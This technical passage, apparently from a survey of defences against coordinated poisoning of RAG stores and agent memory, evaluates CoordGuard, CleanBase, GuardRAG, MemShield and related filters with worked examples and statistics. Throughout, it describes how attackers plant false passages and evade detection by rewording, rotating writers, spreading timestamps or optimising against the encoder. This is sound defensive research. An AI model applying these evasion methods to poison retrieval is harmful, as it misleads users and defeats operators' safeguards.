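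In the second test, the attacker knew everything, including the detector's encoder. An optimisation program kept each document close to the question and pushed the documents apart. CleanBase missed 96.1 percent of these documents on average and all of them in the three largest stores. Attack success was 37.3 percent with CleanBase and 38.7 percent without it, so the scan gave almost no protection.

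Jin and colleagues argue that spreading the documents out to evade detection makes them less effective. In the second test the loss was modest. With no defence in place, average success fell from 48.8 percent for the original attack to 38.7 percent for the spread-out one, which still succeeded 77 percent of the time on HotpotQA. The attack depended on knowing the scan's encoder, which in the test was the public one that the retriever also used. An operator could scan with a different encoder and keep its identity secret, although nobody has shown how much this helps.

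An attacker can evade detection more simply by planting only two documents per question, since a clique needs three. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, this reduced the basic attack's success rate from 42 to 29 percent, but CleanBase could not reduce it further.

### How CoordGuard scores the passages for one question

CoordGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, examines only the passages retrieved for one question, so it needs no access to the rest of the knowledge base and can use the question as a reference point.

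For each retrieved passage i, the program measures its similarity to the question, sᵢ. For each pair of passages, it measures their similarity to each other, Sᵢⱼ. It then calculates an affinity for the pair:

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The smaller of the two question similarities counts, so a pair scores high only if both passages are relevant. Next, the program subtracts the median affinity from each value and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median. It links two passages if the result is above 1. Any connected group C of two or more passages is a candidate, and its score is:

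Φ(C) = (average Sᵢⱼ in C) × (average sᵢ in C) × log(1 + number of passages in C)

Suppose the top five contain three planted passages with a similarity of 0.85 to the question and 0.90 to one another. The two honest passages have similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 to the question, 0.70 to each planted passage and 0.72 to each other. The affinities are:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
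| Two planted passages | 3 | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Planted and first honest | 3 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.560 |
| Planted and second honest | 3 | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| Two honest passages | 1 | 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.540 |

The median is 0.560 and the MAD is 0.035. The planted pairs are 5.9 MADs above the median ((0.765 − 0.560)/0.035) and every other pair is at or below it, so only the planted passages form a group. With natural logarithms, that group's score is 0.90 × 0.85 × ln 4, or about 1.06.

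CoordGuard has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the highest-scoring group whenever there is one. The gated mode removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold set from clean questions, for example the score that 80 percent of them stay below. (Li and colleagues also tried conformal calibration, which gives the false-positive rate a provable bound.)

### Results for the two modes

In the main test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote three encyclopedia-style passages for each question, and the system retrieved five passages in total. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1 percent of the questions, and the success rates below cover only those. All three did so for 52.9 percent. The same small model also wrote the answers, which partly explains the low accuracy:

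| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard, always-filter (e5 encoder) | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, always-filter (Contriever encoder) | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, gated (Contriever encoder) | 33.1% | 31.5% |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which look for agreement among passages, hardly reduced the attack's success. The strongest setting of CoordGuard cut it by more than two-thirds, but the system then answered only 19.2 percent of the questions correctly. The model answered 15.5 percent correctly with no documents, so this setting lost most of the benefit of retrieval. The gated mode is more realistic for an operator whose questions are mostly harmless.

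Removing the planted passages often failed to restore the right answer. Among questions where the attack had worked, always-filtering restored the correct answer in 21 percent of cases, and the model gave a different wrong answer in another 61 percent. Filling the gaps with lower-ranked passages raised the share of correct answers to 40 percent, but in this test the planted passages could not appear in the lower ranks.

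Li and colleagues had added the planted passages after the system's first keyword search, so the search could not screen them out. In a more realistic test, they put the passages in the store, and the share of questions with a planted passage in the top five fell to 76.6 percent. When a planted passage did reach the top five, the attack still succeeded 51.3 percent of the time without a defence and 17.8 percent with always-filtering.

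The dense group seems to matter more than the exact score. When Li and colleagues removed the same number of passages at random, attack success stayed at 47 percent. When they simply removed the largest linked group, it fell to 14.4 percent, about the same as the 13.8 percent they got using the full score on those questions.

### Why questions with one source suffer most

In always-filter mode, CoordGuard removed passages for 90 percent of clean questions. The formula makes this likely because, by definition, about half of all pairs lie at least one MAD from the median, and some of those will usually be above the median. So there is almost always a group to remove, even when no passage is poisoned.

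On Natural Questions, 80 percent of the clean questions that lost accuracy depended on a single source. Suppose the only passages that name a small town's founder come from one article about the town. They resemble each other and match the question closely, so they get a high score and the program removes them, leaving the model without the answer. If ten unrelated articles named the founder in different contexts, the program would probably keep some of their passages.

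Always-filtering reduced accuracy much less on HotpotQA, where the evidence comes from several articles about different subjects. Accuracy there fell by 1.6 points, and attack success fell from 73.5 to 30.9 percent.

The gated mode protects many single-source questions, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from attacks. Li and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen attacked question scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Across seven encoders, the figure was between 66 and 74 percent, where guessing would give 50. Evidence from outside the embeddings, such as each passage's writer or arrival time, could help separate the two.

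### One planted passage, or five

A lone planted passage has no partner to form a group with, so it can escape. CoordGuard may even remove two honest passages that agree with each other and leave the planted one in place. To measure this, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages:

| Planted passages in the top five | Attack success without a defence | With always-filtering |
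|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

The attack's success rate still fell by more than half with one planted passage, probably because that passage sometimes linked to an honest one on the same subject and the program removed both.

CoordGuard also gets weaker when an attacker plants every retrieved passage. With five planted passages per question and k = 5, attack success fell only from 55.7 to 38.3 percent. The method compares each pair of passages with the median pair, so when every passage is planted, it has no genuine ones for comparison.

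Retrieving more passages makes the attack harder but also causes the filter to remove more legitimate passages. With 20 passages retrieved, always-filtering reduced attack success to 10.3 percent but removed an average of 15.8 passages per question. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 20.4 to 12.1 percent.

### Attackers who know about CoordGuard

Li and colleagues also tested attacks that try to lower the score or break up the group. The unmodified attack succeeded on about 15 to 18 percent of questions with always-filtering, depending on the run. The modified versions did better in three cases out of four:

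| Change to the attack | Attack success without a defence | With always-filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Passages written to have less in common | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Passages chosen for a low score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Passages chosen for a low score and for misleading the model | 74% | 22.5% |
| Passages that give conflicting reasons for the same false answer | 67.8% | 14.4% |

The passages lay close together even though they contradicted one another, because each had to name the subject of the question to rank highly.

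The gated mode was easier to beat when its threshold was high. With a threshold that only 5 percent of clean questions exceeded, attackers who chose low-scoring passages reduced the share of attacks that triggered the filter from 33 to 13 percent. Attack success then rose to 50.5 percent, close to the rate with no defence. At the lower threshold used in the main test, this tactic made no clear difference.

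None of these attackers optimised their text directly against the full CoordGuard system. An attacker who did this to CleanBase defeated it almost completely, so CoordGuard's results may overstate how well it would withstand the same kind of attack.

### GuardRAG, RAGDefender and TrustRAG

Several other filters look for clusters among retrieved passages. GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten passages instead of five, discards near-copies and groups the rest using a distance limit that it recalculates for each question. To set the limit, it sorts the distances from each passage to its nearest neighbour and takes the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive distances. Among clusters of three or more passages, it treats those that are large, compact and relevant to the question as more suspicious, and deletes the most suspicious one.

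With five planted passages per question and GPT-4o as the model, GuardRAG reduced attack success from 30 to 8 percent on HotpotQA and from 40 to zero on Natural Questions. Each test used only 100 questions. An attacker who used feedback from the defence to choose more scattered passages succeeded on 23 percent of questions with a weaker model, compared with 77 percent with no defence.

One example shows how such a filter can remove honest evidence. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Of the ten passages, five were planted and named Montgomery County, four were honest and named Lehigh County, and one was an apartment listing. The nine passages that named a county each had a neighbour within a distance of 0.57, but the listing's nearest neighbour was 0.82 away. GuardRAG set its limit at about 0.70, so it grouped all nine into one cluster, deleted them and kept only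 the listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

Jiao and colleagues also added reworded versions of correct passages to clean search results. Accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent, because GuardRAG treated the correct passages as a campaign. News articles based on one press release could easily cause the same problem.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduced RAGDefender, which first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and checks how many passages contain most of the set's key terms. If more than half do, it assumes the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. It then ranks the passages by how often they appear among the most similar pairs and removes the estimated number.

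When planted passages outnumbered honest ones by four to one on Natural Questions, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini from 89 to 2 percent. But each of its two clusters contains at least one passage, so its estimate of the number of planted passages is never zero. RAGDefender would presumably remove at least one passage from a clean set of results too.

According to *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings, then measures how much wording the passages in a group share, so that it does not discard honest passages along with a planted one. A second stage compares the remaining evidence with what the model already knows.

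Published results for TrustRAG differ widely. Jin and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of about 9 percent. In the main test by Li and colleagues, the rate was 31.3 percent with TrustRAG's first stage alone and 27.0 percent with both stages. One likely reason is that many of the attacks in the first study began every passage with the target question. The passages in the second study had no shared opening, so they were probably harder to group. Jin and colleagues also found that TrustRAG increased the time per question from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds.

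Wei and colleagues found a similar weakness when they mixed planted passages from three different attacks. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B, *PoisonedRAG* alone succeeded against TrustRAG on 2 percent of questions, while five passages drawn at random from the three attacks succeeded on 13 percent. On HotpotQA, the rate rose from 7 to 21 percent. An attacker can therefore weaken a cluster-based filter just by combining several attacks.

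### Reworded Sybils

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested how far rewording alone can hide a campaign. For each question, a language model wrote six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. Lee and Kim call these passages polymorphic Sybils because they pose as independent sources and vary in form. For comparison, Lee and Kim made groups of six nearly identical passages.

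A common way to find copies is to divide the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If each passage has 60 distinct words and they share 30, the overlap is 30/90, or 0.33. The reworded passages had an average overlap of about 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.60 caught all the groups of copies and none of the reworded groups.

Embeddings worked better, but only at some cost to harmless passages. All three of the thresholds below caught every group of copies:

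| Cosine similarity threshold | Reworded groups caught | Harmless same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Attackers have a reason to reword their passages even if nobody is looking for copies. Lee and Kim gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions: six planted, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0 percent of the questions when the planted passages were copies, and to 22.8 percent when they were reworded.

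The false-positive rates in the table apply to pairs of passages, so the rate for individual passages could be much higher. Suppose a harmless passage shares its topic with 50 others, and each of its 50 pairs independently has a 1.8 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one pair exceeds it is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. CleanBase avoids many of these false alarms by requiring three mutually similar documents, but this rule misses an attacker who inserts only two.

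## Combining the signals into one decision

An operator who checks writers and arrival times as well as embeddings needs a rule for combining these signals into one decision. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, tested such a rule on the long-term memory of AI agents. It is the most direct test so far of the hypothesis that coordinated poisoning leaves traces in metadata.

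### MemShield's three features

When a question arrives, the agent retrieves k memories, usually four. Each memory has a writer, a timestamp and a context tag, such as the session in which the agent saved it. MemShield calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 from this metadata:

- Temporal burst is the share of pairs that arrived within a time Δ of each other: φ₂ = (pairs with |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ Δ) / (k(k − 1)/2).
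- Writer overlap is higher when fewer writers account for the memories: φ₃ = 1 − (number of different writers)/k.
- Context overlap is the share of memories with the most common tag: φ₄ = (memories with that tag)/k.

The numbering starts at 2 because the researchers dropped a first feature, average similarity, on the grounds that the retriever already ranks by similarity.

In one example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains corned beef. The attacker wants the agent to answer yes. Three of the four retrieved memories support that answer, and one writer added them in the same session, at 14:32:01, 14:32:03 and 14:32:05. The fourth is a genuine definition from a wiki, dated March 2024.

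| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal burst | 3 of the 6 pairs are close in time | 0.50 |
| Writer overlap | 1 − 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Context overlap | 3/4 | 0.75 |

### The score and the three tiers

A logistic function turns the three features into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₂φ₂ + β₃φ₃ + β₄φ₄ + b

A program learns the weights β and the constant b from examples. In tests with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the weights were 1.2 for temporal burst, 0.8 for writer overlap and 1.5 for context overlap. A batch is the set of memories retrieved for one question, and the threshold is the score that 95 percent of clean batches stay below. The sandwich batch scores 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags it.

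The full decision has three tiers:

1. If the metadata score exceeds its threshold, MemShield flags the batch without using a language model.
2. Otherwise, a language model acts as a judge. It reads each memory, along with its writer, time and tag, and answers YES if the memory looks malicious or NO if it looks harmless. MemShield records the probability of YES for each memory and flags the batch if the highest one exceeds a second threshold.
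3. If neither tier flags the batch, the agent uses it.

### How split-conformal calibration works

The second threshold comes from split-conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming a shape for the score distribution. Many detectors do assume one. For example, *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a filter for agent memory that compares embeddings and flags any score more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the clean average. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a cutoff of two standard deviations gives 2.3 percent false alarms. For other distributions with the same average and standard deviation, the rate can be as high as 20 percent.

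Conformal calibration uses ranks instead. An operator scores N clean batches that played no part in building the detector. If a new clean batch comes from the same source, nothing distinguishes it from the others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when all the scores are sorted. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) build their proof on this fact in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

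Suppose N = 30 and the operator uses the second-highest clean score as the threshold. The new batch exceeds it only if its score is one of the two highest of the 31, and the chance of that is 2/31, or 6.5 percent.

More generally, let α be the false-positive rate the operator wants. At least N(1 − α) of the clean scores lie at or below the usual percentile threshold, so the chance that a new clean batch exceeds it is at most:

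1 − N(1 − α)/(N + 1) = (1 + Nα)/(N + 1) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

Deshmukh and colleagues used α = 0.05 and N = 30, which gives 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082.

Angelopoulos and Bates remove the extra term by setting a slightly higher threshold. They rank the clean scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. With 30 clean batches and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 30th score, which is the highest. With fewer than 19 clean batches, no score in the sample is high enough to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent.

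The guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, but the detector may then catch nothing. When Mistral 7B was the judge, it gave almost every memory a YES probability near 1, so the threshold was set to 1.0 and no batch could exceed it. An operator would at least notice a threshold of 1.0 before any attack.

The guarantee also requires new clean batches to resemble the old ones. If an agent starts doing a different job, its harmless memories may score higher than before. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of the method that give more weight to recent examples, which helps when the change is gradual.

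### What 30 clean examples can guarantee

The 8.2 percent bound holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. A particular set can give a much higher rate, and the operator has to keep using it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call such calibration sets "unlucky".

When the threshold is the second highest of 30 clean batch scores (the 29th), the true false-positive rate exceeds x if at most one of the 30 falls in the top share x of all clean scores. The probability of this is (1 − x)³⁰ + 30x(1 − x)²⁹. There is therefore an 18 percent chance that the judge's false-positive rate exceeds 10 percent, and about a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 15 percent.

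Bates and colleagues offer a stricter calibration that works for a chosen share of operators, such as 90 percent, but it can catch fewer outliers. Using more examples also helps. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend at least 200, which would usually keep the true rate between about 2 and 8 percent when the target is 5 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which would usually keep it between about 4 and 6 percent.

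### Results with four language models

Deshmukh and colleagues tested every combination of four language models, three retrievers and four datasets, 48 in all. Each combination had 30 clean batches and 60 poisoned ones. The table shows recall for the judge alone, the metadata score alone and the full system:

| Judge model | Judge alone | Metadata alone | Both | False-positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
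| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Average | 38% | 99% | 99% | 9.6% |

Detection depended almost entirely on the metadata score, and adding the judge made no visible difference to recall. As a judge, Llama 70B caught half as many poisoned batches as the smaller Llama 8B. All four models are old and fairly weak by current standards, so a newer judge might do better.

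The metadata score doesn't depend on the language model, so the four identical figures of 99 percent are close to one result repeated four times.

MemShield also used 67.8 percent fewer judge calls than a system that sends every memory to the judge. But two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata score had already flagged nearly all of them. Under the published algorithm, every batch that the metadata score doesn't flag goes to the judge, including all the clean ones that the agent ends up using. In a store with no poisoned memories, the saving would therefore be only about 6 percent, the metadata score's own false-positive rate. (Precision would also be lower in a store where attacks are rare.)

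### Why false alarms exceeded the bound

The measured false-positive rate of 9.6 percent is above the bound of 8.2 percent because the bound covers only the judge. The metadata score has its own threshold, which about 5 percent of clean batches exceed by design. MemShield flags a batch if either tier does, so the combined false-positive rate can be as high as 5 + 8.2 = 13.2 percent.

The Mistral judge could not flag anything, so the metadata score must have caused all of the 6.4 percent. If the score caused about the same share with the other models, their judges added between 3 and 6 percentage points.

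The workshop abstract of *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, describes the results as within the 8.2 percent bound, but the later figures contradict this. According to the slides, 23 of the 48 combinations exceeded a 10 percent target. Each combination had only 30 clean batches, so one false alarm changed its false-alarm rate by 3.3 percentage points.

An operator who wants a 5 percent limit on the whole system could allow each tier 2.5 percent. The corrected threshold of Angelopoulos and Bates requires at least 39 clean batches to meet a 2.5 percent limit.

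### Metadata assigned by the experimenters

Deshmukh and colleagues define coordinated poison as two or more planted memories that share writers, arrive close together and reuse a context tag. MemShield measures the same three properties, so its high recall partly follows from the definition.

The test data make this problem worse. The four datasets contain questions, encyclopedia text and computer code, with no record of who saved each item to an agent's memory, so the experimenters had to assign the writers, times and tags themselves. In the sandwich example, the attacker's account is called "poison_w0". The judge's instructions include the writer's name, so if the tests used similar names, the judge missed most attacks despite a strong hint.

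The metadata of the clean memories matters just as much, because it determines the false-positive rate. On an overall index of coordination, clean batches averaged about 0.18 and poisoned ones about 0.74. Real memories may not be so well separated. Suppose a user spends an afternoon planning a trip to Lisbon, the agent saves four notes in one session, and a later question about Lisbon retrieves all four. The notes share a writer and a tag and were saved within a few hours, so with a wide enough Δ the features are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, all higher than in the sandwich attack.

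Real campaigns fit the definition to varying degrees. Whoever runs the VisionHeight network registered 36 domains within eight minutes, so the timing would stand out. The members of r/poisonai appear to be many different people, so writer overlap would be low.

It is also unclear how many kinds of attack the researchers tried. The abstract mentions 12, but the slides list two for the main test and three more for attackers who adapt. The reported recall of the metadata score also differs, from at least 93 percent in the abstract to 99 percent in the slides.

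### Attackers who change their metadata

The table shows recall in the adaptive tests, where the attacker rotated between writers, spread out the timestamps, or evaded all three features at once. The last column shows how similar changes would affect the sandwich example, assuming that the Llama 8B weights apply to the features without rescaling and that b is 0.19, the value that reproduces the original score of 0.91.

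| Change | Recall in the tests | Score in the example (threshold 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.91 |
| A new writer for each memory | 73% | 0.87 |
| Timestamps spread out | 87% | 0.85 |
| All three features evaded | 47% | 0.64 |

If the attacker changes only one feature, the example stays above the threshold because the other two still contribute. If the attacker changes both writers and times, the score falls to 0.79, which barely meets the threshold. This fits the researchers' conclusion that recall holds up while at least two features still work.

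Rotating writers reduced recall more than spreading out the timestamps did, which is odd because writer overlap has the smallest weight. Perhaps the rotation removed all overlap between writers while some timestamps remained close together.

Small campaigns were also harder to catch. Recall was 73 percent with two planted memories, 93 percent with three and 100 percent with four or more. In the example, two planted memories would score 0.79 if the attacker hid nothing.

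Deshmukh and colleagues say that an attack that evades all three features has become a single-entry attack, which their work does not cover. However, the attacker could still have planted three of the four memories the agent reads, all supporting the same false answer. Much of the remaining 47 percent recall may come from the judge, which caught 38 percent of the original attacks by itself.

### All signals, any signal or a weighted sum

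MemShield adds up the metadata features, then flags a batch if either the total or the judge's score is too high. An operator could instead flag a batch only when every signal is too high.

Suppose there are three signals, and each flags 80 percent of poisoned groups and 5 percent of harmless ones. The results depend heavily on whether the signals are independent or always flag the same groups:

| Rule | Recall, independent | False positives, independent | Recall, identical | False positives, identical |
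|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 80% | 5% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 0.7% | 80% | 5% |
| Any one | 99.2% | 14.3% | 80% | 5% |

Requiring all three signals makes false alarms very rare only if the signals are independent among harmless documents. MemShield's features are probably correlated, since memories from one session usually have the same writer and similar timestamps. An attacker can also evade the rule by changing whichever signal is easiest to change.

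Leong found an example of this problem while looking for agents that retrieve something from memory and then send it to an attacker. The first test looked for retrieval followed by sending, which is also normal office work, and flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of harmless sessions, depending on the model. A second test, which checked the recipient, flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to people outside the company. Requiring both tests to agree still flagged 45 percent, because the recipient check could not clear any external e-mail that the first test had flagged. Leong recommended the first test as a preliminary filter in an earlier version of the paper, but later withdrew the recommendation.

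The "any" rule forces an attacker to evade every signal, but each signal adds false alarms. Researchers who study social media often accept this and make each test strict. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) covers five traces that Twitter accounts can share, such as links to the same pages or hashtags in the same order. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) likewise builds five networks, keeps only the most similar pairs of accounts in each, and connects two accounts if any of the five networks does. If five independent signals each flag 1 percent of harmless pairs, this rule flags 4.9 percent. In one collection of accounts, though, only two of the five signals, shared retweets and similar wording, produced any connections.

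Merging all signals into one network can also hide groups. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining signals on two Twitter datasets. A merged network lost many of the groups that individual signals revealed. Keeping each signal in its own layer and searching the layers together preserved nearly all of these groups and found additional ones. Requiring coordination in every kind of action would find only the most tightly coordinated accounts. Some signals added little to the others, but it was hard to predict which would be most informative.

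### How a weighted sum can count evidence twice

A weighted sum lets a strong signal make up for a weak one. A signal that flags 80 percent of poisoned groups and 5 percent of harmless ones is 16 times as likely to flag a poisoned group, so a flag multiplies the odds of poisoning by 16. Flags from two independent signals this accurate multiply the odds by 16 × 16, or 256. A logistic score adds its features because adding the logarithms of these factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

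If the second signal always agrees with the first, it provides no new evidence, and the odds should rise only by a factor of 16. A sum that treats the two as independent would still raise them by a factor of 256. Learning the weights from examples reduces this double counting, but only to the extent that the signals are as closely related in real use as in the examples. MemShield does this by fitting all three weights together.

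Even slight dependence between test results can raise the false-positive rate when a program combines many of them. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool statistical tests, assumes that the tests are independent. Bates and colleagues applied it to groups of clean items whose results were related only because they shared one calibration set. With three times as many test items as calibration examples, the false-positive rate was 20.5 percent instead of the nominal 5 percent.

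One remedy is to combine the signals first and apply conformal calibration to the final score. The clean batches used for calibration then reflect any correlation between the signals in harmless documents, so the bound applies to the whole decision. CoordGuard's calibrated mode, for example, sets its threshold on a score that combines several similarities. Calibration controls only the false-positive rate, and an attacker can still change how the signals relate in poisoned batches.

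### Adding a different kind of signal

More signals don't help much if they all measure the same thing. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, planted ten documents around each target question in a store of 100,000. They tested a filter that rejected any document matching too many of 5,570 sample questions. The planted documents passed the filter and filled the top ten results.

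Pathak and Sharma then added two tests that compare new documents with one another. One measures how similar their embeddings are, and the other measures how many of the same sample questions they match. Pathak and Sharma set each test to flag about 1 percent of harmless documents and rejected any document that failed even one test. An attacker who spread the planted documents out still held 4.5 of the ten places on average.

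They also proved a limit that applies to any combination of such tests:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the attacker's batches differ from legitimate ones, from 0 if the two are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. To estimate TV, the researchers trained a classifier on every embedding feature they could construct. The classifier caught only 4.2 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

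That result depends on which legitimate uploads the classifier has to distinguish from attacks. It perfectly separated attacks from documents in their natural positions in embedding space. It failed only when Pathak and Sharma moved groups of real documents to unusual positions to imitate uploads on niche subjects. How often genuine uploads occupy such positions is unknown, so the limitation may be less severe in practice.

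Using information from outside the embeddings greatly improved detection. A second detector looked for groups of recent documents that were retrieved by very few different questions. Legitimate new documents usually answer many people's questions, while the planted ones appeared almost only for their target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, this detector caught every attack at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

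The detector has to wait until people have asked some questions, so the first person to ask the target question may get the false answer. A genuine manual for a rarely used product could also look suspicious, because it would be new and few people would ask about it. Attackers could weaken the signal by targeting popular questions or by sending fake queries to make their documents appear in demand. Pathak and Sharma did not test the detector against either method.

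## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong almost every time it flags a document, because harmless documents vastly outnumber planted ones. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the base rate, the share of documents that are poisoned, before choosing a threshold.

### Why most flags are wrong

CleanBase, the scan for dense groups of similar documents, flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless documents in the Natural Questions store. For the basic *PoisonedRAG* attack, Jin and colleagues planted 500 documents there, and the scan missed 9.6 percent of them:

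| | Documents | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 500 | 90.4% | 452 |
| Harmless | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | about 48,270 |

The precision is 452/(452 + 48,270), or 0.9 percent, so about 99 of every 100 flagged documents were harmless.

The same scan did far better on SciFact, a store of 5,183 scientific documents, where it caught every planted document and wrongly flagged only about five. If the attack again used 500 documents, precision was about 99 percent. A lower false-positive rate explains part of the improvement, but the higher base rate matters more. Planted documents made up almost 9 percent of that store, compared with 0.02 percent of the larger one. Even with a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent, precision on SciFact would have been 84 percent.

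The flags on Natural Questions still help narrow a search. Someone checking documents at random would need to read about 16,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a planted one, compared with about 320 if they checked only flagged documents.

MemShield, which scores the writers, times and context tags of an agent's memories, would also raise mostly false alarms if poisoning were rare. Deshmukh and colleagues measured a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 9.6 percent. Two-thirds of their test batches were poisoned, so about 95 percent of the flags were correct. If only one batch in a thousand were poisoned, then at the same rates MemShield would flag 99 of the 100 poisoned batches in every 100,000, along with about 9,590 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 1 percent of its flags (99 of 9,689) would be correct.

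Perfect recall would add one more correct flag to those 99, while halving the false-positive rate would remove almost 4,800 wrong ones. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. In a simpler example from *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture, 1 percent of traffic is an attack and the software is right 90 percent of the time, so about 92 percent of its alarms are false.

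MemShield's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of its flags to be correct, assuming one batch in a thousand is poisoned. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 clean batches to guarantee a rate that low, and each test had 30. If only one batch in ten thousand is poisoned, about 0.1 percent of flags would be correct at MemShield's current false-positive rate.

### When a flag is worth acting on

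Low precision doesn't make a detector useless, because missing an attack may cost far more than checking a harmless document. Let p be the probability that a group of documents is poisoned, given the evidence. Ignoring the group has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when:

prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

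The prior odds are the odds of poisoning before anyone looks at the signals, such as 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in poisoned groups than in harmless ones. For a MemShield flag, it is 0.99/0.096, or about 10. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the flag, about 1 to 97 in this example.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, expresses the threshold as a probability equal to the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. Both versions assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

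The table applies the rule to two stores, using invented costs. In both, a person checks flagged documents before the system uses them.

| | Product support | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $10 | $50 |
| Cost of a miss | $500 | $20,000 |
| Cost ratio | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Odds after a MemShield flag | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| Decision | Ignore | Check |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 20 | 2.5 |

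The medical store should act on evidence that the support store should ignore. But if the system deletes flagged documents without a check, a false alarm in the medical store could remove a genuine warning about a drug. If false alarms then cost $2,000 on average, the cost ratio rises to 0.1 and the operator needs a likelihood ratio of about 100. The medical store should therefore require stronger evidence to delete a document than to check it.

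The support store's answer can also change if scammers start planting fake phone numbers for the company's brand. If one batch in a hundred is then poisoned, the odds that a flagged batch is poisoned rise to about 0.10, well above 0.02. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision depends only on the ratio of the two base rates, each multiplied by its cost. A tenfold increase in the odds of an attack therefore has the same effect on the threshold as a tenfold increase in the cost of a miss.

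An operator can't use a detector's score as the probability p without correcting it for the base rate. MemShield gave the sandwich example a score of 0.91. If two-thirds of its training examples were poisoned, as in the tests, and the score was accurate for that mix, the odds of 0.91/0.09, or about 10, include a factor of 2 from the training data. Dividing by 2 leaves a likelihood ratio of about 5. If one batch in a thousand is poisoned, the probability that this one is poisoned is then about 0.5 percent instead of 91 percent.

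Published accuracy figures show how often attacks must happen before a filter is worth having. CoordGuard, which removes tight clusters from the passages retrieved for one question, makes attacks succeed less often but also lowers accuracy on clean questions. For CoordGuard's calibrated mode, Li and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, where a false alarm means removing passages from a clean question. The measured rate was 9.6 percent, and the filter acted on 51 percent of attacked questions.

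| | Always-filter mode | Calibrated mode, 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on clean questions | 13.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Reduction in attack success | 40.9 points | 25.1 points |
| Break-even if all wrong answers are equally bad | 25% of questions attacked | 7% |
| Break-even if a planted answer is 100 times worse | 1 question in 300 | 1 in 1,250 |

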